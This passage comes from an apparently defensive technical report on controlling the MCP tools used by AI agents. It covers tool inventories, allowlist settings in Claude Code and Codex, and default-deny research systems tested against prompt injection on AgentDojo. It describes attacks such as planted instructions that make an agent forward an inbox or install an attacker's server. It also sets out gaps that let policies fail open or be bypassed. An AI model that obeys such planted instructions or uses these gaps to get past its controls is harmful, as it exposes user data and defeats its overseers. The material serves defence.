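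Hao and Tan's proposed Semantic MCP-BOM focuses on what each tool means to the agent. It labels a tool as a source if it supplies data and as a sink if it does something consequential with data, such as sending it. A rule against dangerous combinations of tools needs these labels.

| Information | SkillFortify lockfile | Semantic MCP-BOM |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version and format | Component identity and tool names |
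| Hash of the contents | Yes | None listed |
| Description and inputs | No | Both, for each tool |
| What the tool can do | Capabilities its author declares | Source and sink roles, and labels for high-risk inputs |
| Dependencies | Names and versions | Relies on the component inventory it extends |
| Safeguards | No | Policy rules, input checks and support for audit logs |
| Supporting evidence | Scan result, its date and a trust score | Optional records of what happened in actual runs |
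| Credentials, approver and expiry | No | None listed |

The third proposal, the Agent Bill of Materials, accompanies *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers. Chu released it as a schema that defines a record's fields, with a validator and 12 automated tests. A validator can reject a record with a missing field, but it can't check whether the record is true. Someone also has to find the tools and fill in the fields first.

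SkillFortify is the closest of the three to a working inventory tool. It scanned 540 skills in about 0.3 seconds. In ten test setups, it produced identical lockfiles when run twice, so a difference between two lockfiles means something has changed. Hao and Tan published research code that includes a checker for their records, but they built it to test servers in three sample workflows.

SkillFortify's records are less informative than they look. The lockfile lists the capabilities that a skill's author claims, although a separate command compares these claims with what the code appears to do. The labels are also broad, and "net_access" in Bhardwaj's example would fit both an email tool that contacts only its provider and one that sends copies of emails to a thief.

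For an MCP server, SkillFortify reads the settings file used to start it. If that file names a package without a version, the package can change while the file and its hash stay the same. Bhardwaj reports that the scanner caught 93% of malicious samples with no false alarms, but a program had generated all the samples, malicious and harmless. The scanner missed all eight samples that relied on confusion between package names, because recognising them requires information from a registry.

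The evidence for the Semantic MCP-BOM is stronger on the value of recording more than components. Hao and Tan ran 2,579 attack tests on four models, and 31.9% succeeded. They then checked whether they could detect four common mistakes by server developers, such as accepting any address as a recipient, from the fixed fields in their records. The checker's F1 score, which combines the share of mistakes found with the share of reports that are correct, was 0.727. If the two shares were equal, each would be about 73%. After the researchers improved the servers, the number of findings fell from 27 to 16.

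Two other mistakes did not show up in fixed fields and could be detected only from a record of actual runs. One was passing data from a source to a sink without limits, and the other was letting text in an image influence a later call. An inventory can therefore show that the assistant is able to read invoices and send email, but not that it sent an invoice to the wrong customer.

### A sample entry for an email tool

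A useful entry would combine the technical fields with administrative ones that neither record in the table includes. The example entry below is for an imaginary server, accounts-mail, that lets the office assistant send email. The hashes are shortened and invented.

| Field | Entry | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` on the server accounts-mail | Another server may have a tool with the same name |
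| Source | npm package, published from the email provider's own account | A copy from another publisher needs its own review |
| Version and hash | 2.3.1, `sha256:4b7e…` | New code cancels the approval |
| Description hash | `sha256:c10a…`, covering the name, description and input rules | New text for the model cancels the approval |
| Permissions | Send from the accounts address to existing customers; no access to the inbox | Calls outside these limits fail |
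| Credentials | Token "mail-accounts-07", stored in the company's password vault | Staff know which token to cancel after an incident |
| Data reached | All text and attachments in the emails it sends, including invoices | Shows what a malicious version could steal |
| Risk class | High, because nobody can recall a sent email | Decides how often to review the tool and when to ask a person |
| Approver | Finance systems administrator, 1 December 2026 | Someone is responsible for the decision |
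| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or earlier if either hash changes | An unused or forgotten tool loses its approval |

The entry names the credential but doesn't contain it, because an inventory of working tokens would be an obvious target for attackers. The permissions field should state who enforces each limit. A runtime's check on recipients would not have stopped postmark-mcp, so in that case the email provider would have to enforce the limit.

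Expiry should depend on when the company last reviewed the tool. SkillFortify's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1, depends on when the publisher last updated it:

score after *t* days = initial score × e^(−0.01*t*)

At this rate the score halves about every 69 days, but a new release stops the decline and triggers a recalculation. postmark-mcp released new versions so quickly that its score would hardly have decayed.

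If the company has 40 tools and spends 15 minutes every three months keeping each entry up to date, the reviews take 40 hours a year. It can save some of this time by recording the source, version and credentials once for each server, since all of a server's tools usually share them. It could also give low-risk tools later expiry dates.

### A remote server that changes without notice

The sample entry works for a package installed on the company's own computer. With a remote server, the company never receives the code and so can't hash it. The version number can't replace the hash, because some of the tools that Chen and colleagues monitored changed while their version numbers stayed the same. The agencies recommend an allowlist of "tools and versions", which works only if a given version of a tool doesn't change.

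The entry should then read "code hash: unavailable", since an empty field could look like an oversight. The company can still record the description hash and require a new approval when it changes, as Fogel recommends. The runtime must compare the hashes before it passes anything to the model, because the new text may contain the attack, as in Deadbugz.

Hashing each tool separately is better than hashing the whole list, because a single hash would change whenever a server added tools after a login. With separate hashes, approved tools could disappear and reappear without a new request for approval.

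The company would still miss a change in what the operator does if the description stayed the same. It can make its approval expire sooner and limit the data it sends. The NSA also recommends filtering outgoing connections to allow only specified addresses and methods of access.

### A tool that exists for one task

If the assistant writes a script to convert one unusual invoice, there is no purchase to record, and an administrator may not have time to review the code. A person can instead approve a class of tools in advance, such as scripts that run in a sandbox with access to one invoice and no network. The runtime would then automatically create an entry for each script with its hash, the task, the sandbox's limits and an expiry at the end of the task. The "approver" field would list the rule that allowed the script and the person who approved that rule.

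The company should keep the entry after the script is deleted. If a customer later reports a wrong total, the company can find out which code produced the PDF, provided it also kept a copy of that code, since a hash can only confirm that a copy is the right one.

The agent must not write these entries itself, or it could describe a script that reads the whole customer database as a PDF converter. The joint guidance supports this separation by recommending that agents have no write access to logs and no power to change their own privileges. It also recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, which would prevent a leftover script from using its earlier access.

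### A server that nobody reported

An inventory that depends on people filling in a form will miss some servers. An employee may connect the assistant to a useful server and never mention it. Sometimes nobody knows there is anything to report, as when Codex added the attacker's server in the Downloads-folder case.

The NSA recommends regularly scanning the company's network for MCP servers that are unauthorised, have known flaws or don't require a login. It suggests comparing each scan with the last, because servers may move between ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections.

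A scan finds only servers that accept network connections. A local server can exchange messages directly with the agent on the same computer without opening a port. A server run by another company is outside the network, although the connection to it may appear in the logs of a filter on outgoing traffic. To find local servers, an administrator would also have to search the agents' settings files, including those in project folders.

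The company can then compare the servers it found with the inventory, as the agencies recommend doing for agents. Any unlisted server needs investigation, and a listed server that is no longer running may have left behind a credential that still works. Between scans, an unlisted server can operate freely unless the runtime refuses to load it, so the scan is mainly useful for finding agents that are entirely outside the company's control.

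### When the record must be made at loading

A record made at purchase can describe the vendor, the contract and the version that the company tested. That is enough to decide whether to do business with a publisher. It is also a reasonable basis for approving a local tool with a pinned version, provided the installer checks the pin, which the agents in the Plugin4Shell case did not do.

The runtime has to make a new record whenever it loads a tool that could differ from the one somebody reviewed. This applies to every remote server, every package without a fixed version, and anything the agent found or wrote itself. It also applies when the company changes a tool's settings, because a familiar email tool with a new token may be able to send messages from the director's account.

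"Loading" here means the moment before a tool becomes available to the model, and it can happen several times in a session. The runtime would record the tool's source, hashes, credentials and limits, then compare them with the approved entry. If they match, the tool loads without interrupting the employee. If they don't match or the runtime can't reach the inventory, a default-deny runtime blocks the tool. The agencies likewise recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. For the office assistant, an unlisted PDF converter stays unavailable until an administrator approves it, even if the employee has already clicked "install".

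## Claude Code's managed settings: default-deny in a product

Whether a company can make its agents refuse unlisted tools depends on the products its staff use. By default, Claude Code lets anyone who runs it connect any MCP server, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, and Anthropic does not audit the security of any of these servers. An administrator can change this default through managed settings, which the company deploys to employees' computers and which override the employees' own settings.

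### Four levels of restriction

| Policy | What the administrator sets | Can an employee add an unlisted server? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | A `managed-mcp.json` file that defines the servers | No |
| Enforced ("hard") allowlist | `allowedMcpServers`, with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` turned on | No |
| Allowlist that users can widen ("soft") | `allowedMcpServers` alone | Yes, by adding it to their own allowlist |
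| Denylist alone | `deniedMcpServers` | Yes, unless it matches the denylist |

The first two policies are default-deny. Under a fixed set, every employee gets the same servers, which the administrator configures. Claude Code then ignores servers that come with plugins, though it still loads a few that the surrounding application supplies, such as the VS Code extension's own server. Under an enforced allowlist, employees choose from the approved servers and set them up themselves.

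A soft allowlist prevents little besides accidents, because Claude Code combines the allowlists from every level of settings, including the user's own file and the project's. If the office assistant ran on Claude Code and followed a planted instruction, as Codex did in the Downloads-folder case, it could add both the attacker's server and the allowlist entry that permits it.

Anthropic explains that if an administrator turns on the setting that makes an allowlist binding but never supplies a list, every server that passes the denylist will normally load. A similarly named setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, locks the rules about what the agent may do and does not affect the list of servers.

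### One new server under different lists

Suppose an employee finds a remote PDF converter and tries to add it, and only the administrator's allowlist counts.

| Administrator's allowlist | Converter not on the denylist | Converter on the denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Loads | Blocked |
| Set, but empty | Blocked | Blocked |
| Filled, without the converter | Blocked | Blocked |
| Filled, with the converter | Loads | Blocked |

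If an administrator deletes the last remaining entry from the allowlist, the empty list blocks the converter, but deleting the whole setting allows it. A denylist blocks nothing whether it is empty or missing.

The denylist takes precedence in every conflict. Employees can add entries to it but can't remove the company's, so their own settings can only make it stricter.

Servers that the company provides generally skip the allowlist but are still checked against the denylist. Before version 2.1.259, Claude Code also checked the servers in the fixed-set file against any allowlist. If a company had used the allowlist to keep some of those servers off, most of them would load after the update, and Anthropic warns that this happens without a prompt or notice. An unedited settings file can therefore permit more after an update.

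### Names, addresses and launch commands

An entry can identify a server by its name, its web address or the command that starts it.

| Entry | What Claude Code compares | What can change while the entry still matches |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The label the user gave the server | The server's address and all its code |
| Web address | The address, with wildcards if the administrator uses them | The operator's code and tool descriptions |
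| Launch command | The command and every argument, in order | The program behind the command, and its environment variables |

Anthropic warns that a name entry in the allowlist "is not a security control", because a user can call any server "github". Adding an address entry stops remote servers from being allowed by name alone, and adding a command entry does the same for local servers. Neither entry restricts the other type of server. In one of Anthropic's examples, the allowlist contains the name "github" and a single launch command. A local server called "github" is blocked because its command doesn't match, but a remote server called "github" loads regardless of its address.

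Matching the launch command is the strictest comparison for local servers, but it doesn't check what the program contains. One of the examples allows `npx -y approved-package`, where `npx` is npm's program for running packages. The command names no version, so it would let in a hostile update like the one to postmark-mcp unless the administrator added the exact version. If the command instead starts a script stored on the computer, anyone who can edit that script can change the tool, and the entry would still allow it.

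Claude Code also ignores a local server's environment variables when it compares commands. A user can set these values before a program starts, and some change what code the program loads. An administrator who wants to control these variables has to define the server in the fixed-set file.

For a remote server, the web address is the most reliable of the three kinds of entry, because it at least ties the approval to one operator's site. An entry such as `https://*.example.com/*` accepts every subdomain, so it makes sense only if the company trusts everyone who can create one. None of the three contains a hash of the code or of the tool descriptions, so a company that wants its approval to lapse when either changes needs another check.

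### Restricting marketplaces

A separate setting, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, limits where plugins come from. It works like the server allowlist. If it isn't set, users can add any marketplace. An empty list blocks all marketplaces, including Anthropic's official one, and a filled list allows only the ones it names. Claude Code applies the setting when a user adds a marketplace and whenever it installs or updates a plugin. If the company drops a marketplace from the list, Claude Code stops installing and updating plugins from it, so an administrator should also look for plugins that staff have already installed from there.

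Anthropic points out that the rule covers the marketplace, not the individual plugins in it, so a careful company would run its own marketplace containing only reviewed plugins, each with a pin. If a plugin is a zip archive with a recorded hash, Claude Code refuses a download that doesn't match. Git plugins lacked this kind of check in the Plugin4Shell case. But users can tie the marketplace's catalogue only to a branch or tag, so anyone who can edit the catalogue can also replace the pins.

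An approved marketplace can still list a plugin that Claude Code builds by running a command on the user's computer. Blocking such plugins requires a separate setting. Any MCP servers in a plugin still have to pass the server allowlist, but that list doesn't cover the plugin's skills and hooks, so the marketplace rule matters more for them.

### When the policy is missing

A control fails open if a fault lets everything through, and fails closed if a fault blocks everything. Claude Code can do either, depending on the fault and on whether the company stores the policy on each device or Claude Code fetches it from Anthropic's servers.

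| Fault | What Claude Code does by default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first fetch fails and there is no stored copy | Starts without the fetched policy | Fails open |
| A later fetch fails | Uses most of the stored copy | Keeps the last known policy |
| The policy file on the device is absent | Starts without it | Fails open |
| The policy file is not valid JSON, the format it requires | Refuses to start | Fails closed |
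| The operating system denies access to the file, and there is no other policy | Starts without it | Fails open |

If `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is on, Claude Code exits when it can't fetch the policy. Anthropic recommends checking the network before turning the setting on, because nobody can start Claude Code while the policy server is unreachable. A new computer hasn't fetched the setting yet, so a company that wants the setting to apply at first launch has to store it on the device. Anthropic can also require the policy for some Team and Enterprise logins.

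Claude Code doesn't try to fetch the policy if the user's shell points it to another model provider or a different address for Anthropic's service. The exit setting doesn't help, because such a session doesn't wait for a policy. The company's claude.ai policy also doesn't apply to an automated job that logs in with a key from Anthropic's developer console, because that key belongs to a different organisation from the company's claude.ai account.

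Storing the policy on the device fixes these cases but not others. A session in Anthropic's cloud can't read a file on the employee's laptop. On the employee's machine, Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app that runs on Claude Code, normally reads the device's policy but never fetches the one from the claude.ai console. Anthropic says remote Cowork sessions get neither policy, although claude.ai still checks some marketplace additions.

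A company whose staff use both local and cloud sessions therefore needs both kinds of policy. When both are present, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the fetched policy and ignores the file on the device, with exceptions such as the MCP denylist and the lock on the allowlist. Its `/status` command shows which source it used and which it skipped.

Anthropic calls fetched settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Employees can bypass them without administrator rights on a computer their employer doesn't manage. A protected file on a managed device is harder to bypass, but an employee with administrator rights on that device can edit it.

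### Codex and GitHub Copilot

Codex has a stricter rule for names. Once an administrator sets a list, Codex enables a server only if both its name and its identity (a launch command or web address) match an entry (OpenAI's *Managed configuration*). Codex would block the remote server called "github" in the earlier example unless its address was also on the list. An empty list disables every server.

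In June 2026, OpenAI documented that the cloud version of this policy failed open, meaning that Codex continued without it if Codex had no valid stored copy and could not fetch a new one. Codex changes quickly, so a company should test its current version by starting it on a new computer with the policy server blocked. Administrators can also store requirements on the device.

OpenAI's defaults for plugins depend on the customer's plan. In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, new plugins and apps are generally off until an administrator enables them, while in ChatGPT Business apps are on by default, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. For some apps, an administrator can also decide in advance whether to allow all new actions added to an approved app, only those that read data, or none. Either restriction would stop an approved document app from gaining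 a "send" action unnoticed, but neither would have stopped postmark-mcp, which changed an action that users already had.

In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a marketplace restriction for VS Code and Copilot's command-line agent. The setting has the same name as Claude Code's and also allows plugins only from the marketplaces an administrator lists.

### The people who approve exceptions

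Under a hard allowlist, an administrator decides whether a new server may load, but the employee may still have to answer prompts about what an approved server does. The usual worry is prompt fatigue, in which people who have seen many routine requests approve the next one without reading it. That is plausible, but none of the studies described so far measured how often people approve requests.

A high acceptance rate alone would not show whether employees read the prompts. If an employee sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful prompt appears on average once every 20 working days. An employee who approves everything has an acceptance rate of 100%, while one who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes has a rate of 99.9%. A company could tell them apart only by occasionally sending a harmless test request that should be refused, as many companies do with fake phishing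 emails.

Some prompts leave little room for judgement. For example, when a company's fetched policy contains a hook, Claude Code shows the employee a security dialog before applying it. This gives the employee some protection if someone has tampered with the policy. But the program exits if the employee refuses, so someone who needs to work and can't read the hook's script has no practical choice but to approve it. Claude Code remembers the approval and normally asks again only when the settings that need approval change.

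Codex reduces prompts by asking for approval of only some calls. According to OpenAI, a tool labelled destructive always needs approval, even if it is also labelled read-only. This rule doesn't cover the many destructive tools that lack the label.

A company can also have an automatic reviewer handle approvals instead of a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this set-up for OpenAI's own staff, which it uses so that routine work continues and riskier actions stop. Administrators at other companies can require the same reviewer and write part of its policy in ordinary language, such as an instruction to treat uploads to unapproved file-sharing sites as high risk. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but a prompt injection might mislead it.

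In addition to the reviewer, OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox, and its network rules allow expected sites, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Most requests then need no individual decision, which leaves more time for the unusual ones.

### The cost of waiting

The most serious argument against default-deny is that it can make a company less safe. An employee who needs a PDF of an invoice today, but expects an answer about a tool next week, may upload the invoice to a free website or use a personal AI account. The company's data then goes to a service that nobody has reviewed and that leaves no record in the company's logs, even though the allowlist looks strict.

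The outcome depends on how many people go around the policy and how much riskier their alternative is. Let *s* be the share of refused employees who do so, and *m* the risk of their alternative divided by the risk of the tool they asked for. If everyone else ends up with no risk at all, default-deny increases the total risk when:

*s* × *m* > 1

If 10% of them use something five times as risky, the policy still halves the risk, but if 30% do, it raises the risk by half. The break-even point is below 20%, because even approved tools carry some risk.

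The evidence for the objection is circumstantial. The NSA advises companies to scan for unauthorised MCP servers, which suggests that it expects them to find some, but people may install these servers for many reasons besides slow approval. Developers can, however, easily avoid managed settings by changing products. Anthropic notes that the settings apply only to Claude Code, so they do not bind a developer who calls the same model from another program.

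Claude Code also doesn't always tell employees when a policy blocks a server. An employee who tries to add a blocked server sees a message about company policy, but if a new policy blocks a server that already worked, the server disappears from the list without warning. The employee may think this is a fault and look for another tool. Anthropic tells administrators to announce such changes. Claude Code has no built-in catalogue of approved servers, so the company has to publish one, perhaps on an internal wiki or as a plugin marketplace.

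The simplest reply is to review requests faster. Claude Code checks for new fetched settings at startup and every hour during a session, so most of a week's wait for a server would come from the company's own review. OpenAI's *Introducing Admin plugin* describes a system that automatically grants requests for product features if they meet preset criteria and sends the rest to a person. A company could handle tools the same way. For example, it might automatically approve a pinned package that is at least two weeks old and runs in a sandbox with one folder and no network. The PDF converter would qualify, and the contact exporter would go to a reviewer.

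Setting different rules for different people and actions can also speed things up. Codex lets administrators assign policies by group, so developers could have a longer list of servers than the accounts department. If an employee belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching policy and doesn't fill any gaps from the second. In ChatGPT, an app can be allowed to read without asking but still need approval to make changes. That suits a calendar better than a customer database, where reading may be the main risk.

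While an unfamiliar tool is under review, the company could let the employee try it in a sandbox with no real credentials. The employee could run the converter at once on a made-up invoice, and if the result is useless, nobody needs to finish the review. A trial can't show that the tool is safe, and it doesn't help someone who has to send a real invoice that afternoon. For that employee, the company needs an approved converter or a person who can make the PDF by hand.

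None of these replies helps if the request is still refused. A refusal that names an approved alternative gives the employee less reason to go elsewhere. Claude Code can record which MCP servers and tools people use, so an administrator could see whether staff use the alternative. If they don't, the administrator would have to ask them whether they stopped making PDFs or now make them on a website, because the record doesn't cover that.

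## Research systems that refuse tool calls by default

Several research systems refuse each tool call unless it is explicitly allowed, whereas Claude Code's server allowlist determines whether an employee's agent may load an email server, but not whether the agent should send a particular invoice to a particular address. Progent, one of the research systems, cut the attack success rate in a standard test from 39.9% to 1.0% (Shi, He and colleagues, *Progent*, 2025). But nearly all the tests of these systems used a fixed set of tools, so they give little evidence about tools an agent picks up as it works.

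### Admitting a tool and permitting a call

A company admits a tool once, or again whenever the tool changes, and judges it by its source, its code and what it can do. The runtime has to permit or refuse every call, and the right answer depends on the task. An agent needs its tool for sending email if the user says "email Alice an update". If the user only wants a summary of unread messages, the same tool gives an attacker a way to steal them, so no decision made at installation can be right for both tasks.

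*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed purpose and can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's purpose depends on what the user asks for, and may change with the next request. If the user asks it to comment on an issue in a project tracker, it needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs that access. Writing a new policy for every request is too much work for a person, so Progent uses a language model to do it.

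### Progent's rules

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the call's inputs, such as an exact value or a text pattern. When the agent requests a call, Progent checks only the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls, and applies the first rule whose conditions are met. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

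Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to email invoice 1042 to Anna, a customer. A suitable policy could have three rules.

| Rule | Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | `read_file` | `path` is `invoices/1042.pdf` |
| 2 | Allow | `send_email` | `to` is `anna@example.com` |
| 3 | Forbid | `send_email` | `bcc` is not empty |

Progent would then handle the assistant's calls as follows.

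| Call | What Progent finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1042 | Rule 1 matches | Allowed |
| Email Anna, with no hidden copy | Rule 3 does not match, but rule 2 does | Allowed |
| Email Anna, with a hidden copy to someone else | Rule 3 matches before Progent reaches rule 2 | Refused |
| Email a stranger | Neither email rule matches | Refused by default |
| Convert a file with a new PDF tool | No rule names the tool | Refused by default |

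Rule 3 covers only hidden copies that the agent requests, not ones that the tool adds, as postmark-mcp did.

A rule can also set what happens after a refusal. The runtime may end the task, ask the user, or return an error message to the agent. The default message gives the reason for the refusal and suggests trying other tools or inputs. This helps the agent resume the user's task after a blocked attack, but it encourages the agent to look for a way around the refusal.

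### How a model writes and updates the policy

At the start of a task, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes the rules. It can revise them after each tool call, because an agent often discovers what it needs along the way. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require another tool.

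Progent controls these revisions with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An update that meets this condition is a narrowing, such as limiting Slack messages to one recipient. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if a planted instruction has influenced the model that writes the policy. Alice's request is genuine and the stranger's is not, but the solver classifies both as expansions. The approver, which may be a person or a fixed setting, decides whether to allow each one.

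### Progent's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests how agents handle prompt injection. It contains 97 ordinary user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office systems. The testers plant instructions in the emails, web pages and other data that the agent's tools return. They record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

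Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies. They compared four ways of handling updates.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Narrowings applied, expansions refused | Below 1.0% |
| All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

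The headline figure of 1.0% comes from a setting that simulates a careless user, in which Progent accepts every policy update whatever the solver finds. The figure therefore shows how well GPT-4o writes policies, not how well the solver limits them. Most of the improvement came from the first policy alone.

That first policy benefits from the simplicity of AgentDojo's tasks. According to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, do. It gives the agent about 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and the agent should follow some of the instructions it encounters, such as a request to log in before paying. They found that Progent became much less useful because the model struggled to write accurate rules for so many tools.

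Shi and colleagues report that agents were about as useful on AgentDojo with Progent as without it. Two later teams found that Progent made agents less useful. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, reran Progent with GPT-4o and found that the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from about 81% to 68%. The generated rules often accepted only the inputs that the model had anticipated. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tested Progent with four other models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did best, completion fell from 88% to 82% on AgentDojo but from 77% to 22% on AgentDyn. Both teams were promoting rival systems, but their results on usefulness are consistent with those of Li and colleagues.

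### AgentCap's signed tokens

AgentCap, which Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, does not use a model to write policies. A person writes the policy before the agent starts work. For each call, the agent needs a token, a digitally signed permission that covers one action by one agent in one session. AgentCap issues a token only if the request passes seven checks:

1. AgentCap has not already confined the agent for suspicious behaviour.
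2. The tool is in the catalogue.
3. Protected inputs, such as a payment's recipient, do not come solely from untrusted text.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the agent has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps.
7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already have a token for checking the balance.

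The third check addresses prompt injection most directly. If a supplier's document contains a planted instruction to pay a stranger, the agent may correctly describe the call as paying a bill, but AgentCap refuses it because the recipient appears only in the document. The same check could block legitimate work. If a customer emails a new address, the agent can't use it unless the employee repeats it or the policy treats that part of the email as trusted.

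The trust score could also penalize an honest agent. It starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money. A single refusal at the start would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal results before it could send money. Three refusals in a row would bring the score below 0.3, at which point AgentCap cancels all the agent's tokens and confines it. An assistant that kept asking for an unlisted PDF converter could therefore lose its email tool too.

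On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without an attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's tool definitions and task descriptions, then left them unchanged during the tests. They knew every tool and every kind of task in advance, but a company whose agent finds new tools does not. Some attacks still succeeded because the policy left an input unprotected or did not mark a source as untrusted.

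AgentCap also includes a program that checks a policy for conflicts before use. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because one rule required an earlier permission for deletion and another rule prohibited combining the two. A company could run this check whenever it adds a tool, since a new rule may break an old one.

### AgentWarden's shorter tool list

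AgentWarden, described in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026), also limits which tools the agent is shown. It sorts each request into one of six types, such as summarising or web research, and shows the agent only the tools for that type. For summarising, this cuts the list from 15 tools to 4. AgentWarden also adds the other known tools to the runtime's denylist.

Every call then goes through a filter. Fixed rules always block a few dangerous tools, including the one for running shell commands, and check for suspicious inputs. If the rules don't decide the case, a small language model judges the call, unless the tool is one of a few that AgentWarden treats as safe. The researchers trained this model on only 273 examples, about 95% of which were calls to block, and it wrongly blocked around 22 harmless attempts to write files.

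A second model was supposed to learn from past sessions which tools each type of task needs. In production testing, it allowed the same single tool, memory search, for every type of task, so AgentWarden fell back on hand-written defaults.

On AgentDojo, AgentWarden barely reduced the attack success rate, from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to the fact that the benchmark's attacks arrive in tool results, while AgentWarden controls tool calls. But Progent and AgentCap also control calls, and they stopped most of the attacks. A more likely explanation is that AgentWarden's rules target tools such as the shell, while AgentDojo's attackers mostly misuse ordinary email and payment tools. A system has to compare a call's inputs with the user's task to catch those attacks.

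The table shows results under attack, first without the defence and then with it.

| System and tester | Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, tested by Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 83.9% → 79.9% |
| Progent, tested by Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% → 1.4% | 72.9% → 24.3% |
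| AgentCap, tested by Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentCap, tested by Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AgentWarden, tested by Sidik and Rokach | AgentDojo | DeepSeek-chat | 90.3% → 88.9% | 78.5% → 77.1% |

The rates without a defence range from 6% to 90% on the same benchmark. The models differ, and the teams probably also set up or scored the tests differently, so each "before" figure can be compared only with the "after" figure beside it.

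These systems can refuse only the calls that reach them. When Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to another runtime, DeepAgents, that runtime's local shell ran commands without passing through the filter. Progent has a similar gap if a company installs it as a separate relay between the agent and its servers, because tools built into the agent bypass the relay.

### Agentao's complete decision order

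Agentao, the research runtime that separates registration from authorization, responds to a tool call with allow, ask or deny. Jin and colleagues list all the steps it goes through, in order, and the first one that applies determines the response.

| Step | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The call breaks a built-in safety rule | Deny |
| 2 | The agent is in read-only mode and the tool is not read-only | Deny |
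| 3 | A restriction for this particular run matches | Deny |
| 4 | A rule set by the user or the surrounding application matches | Allow, ask or deny, as the rule states |
| 5 | A rule of the current permission mode matches | Allow, ask or deny, as the rule states |
| 6 | The tool is marked as needing confirmation | Ask |
| 7 | None of the above | Allow |

Steps 1 to 3 come first so that a broad permission later can't override them. For example, if the office assistant is in read-only mode, a rule allowing email to existing customers has no effect.

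Because of step 7, Agentao allows registered tools by default. It rejects a call to a tool it doesn't know, but once it has registered a new tool from a connected server, the result depends on the tool's own confirmation mark if no rule covers that tool. An administrator could close this gap by ending step 5 with a rule that matches every tool and returns "deny", or "ask" if someone is available to respond.

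Jin and colleagues illustrate Agentao with three worked examples but report no measurements. In one, a customer-support agent can send a reply only if the tool call includes a confidence value of at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so a prompt injection that causes the model to send a harmful reply might also cause it to report high confidence. Unlike Progent, Agentao instructs the model not to attempt the same action by other means after a refusal.

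### When a new tool appears

Suppose a connected server starts offering the PDF converter while the assistant is working, and nobody has written a rule for it.

| System | What happens to a call to the new tool | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Refused | A model proposes a rule, and the approver accepts or rejects it |
| AgentCap | Refused, because the tool is not in the catalogue | A person adds it to the policy |
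| AgentWarden | The small model judges the call if no fixed rule blocks it | A person adds a fixed rule |
| Agentao | Refused until registered, then allowed or sent to a person according to the tool's mark | A person adds a rule |

AgentWarden uses a denylist, which can't include a tool that nobody knew about. The agent's instructions wouldn't mention the converter, but the agent might learn of it elsewhere. The model that was supposed to learn each task's needs couldn't account for the converter either, because it only gives a yes or no for each of 17 fixed tools.

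Whether Progent allows the converter also depends on when it appears. A converter that appears during a task stays blocked unless the approver accepts a rule for it. If it is still there when the next task begins, the model may include it in the new policy it writes for that task. Three of the four approval settings accept a task's first policy without review, and the solver has no earlier policy to compare it with. Progent could therefore refuse the converter in one task and allow it in the next without anyone approving it.

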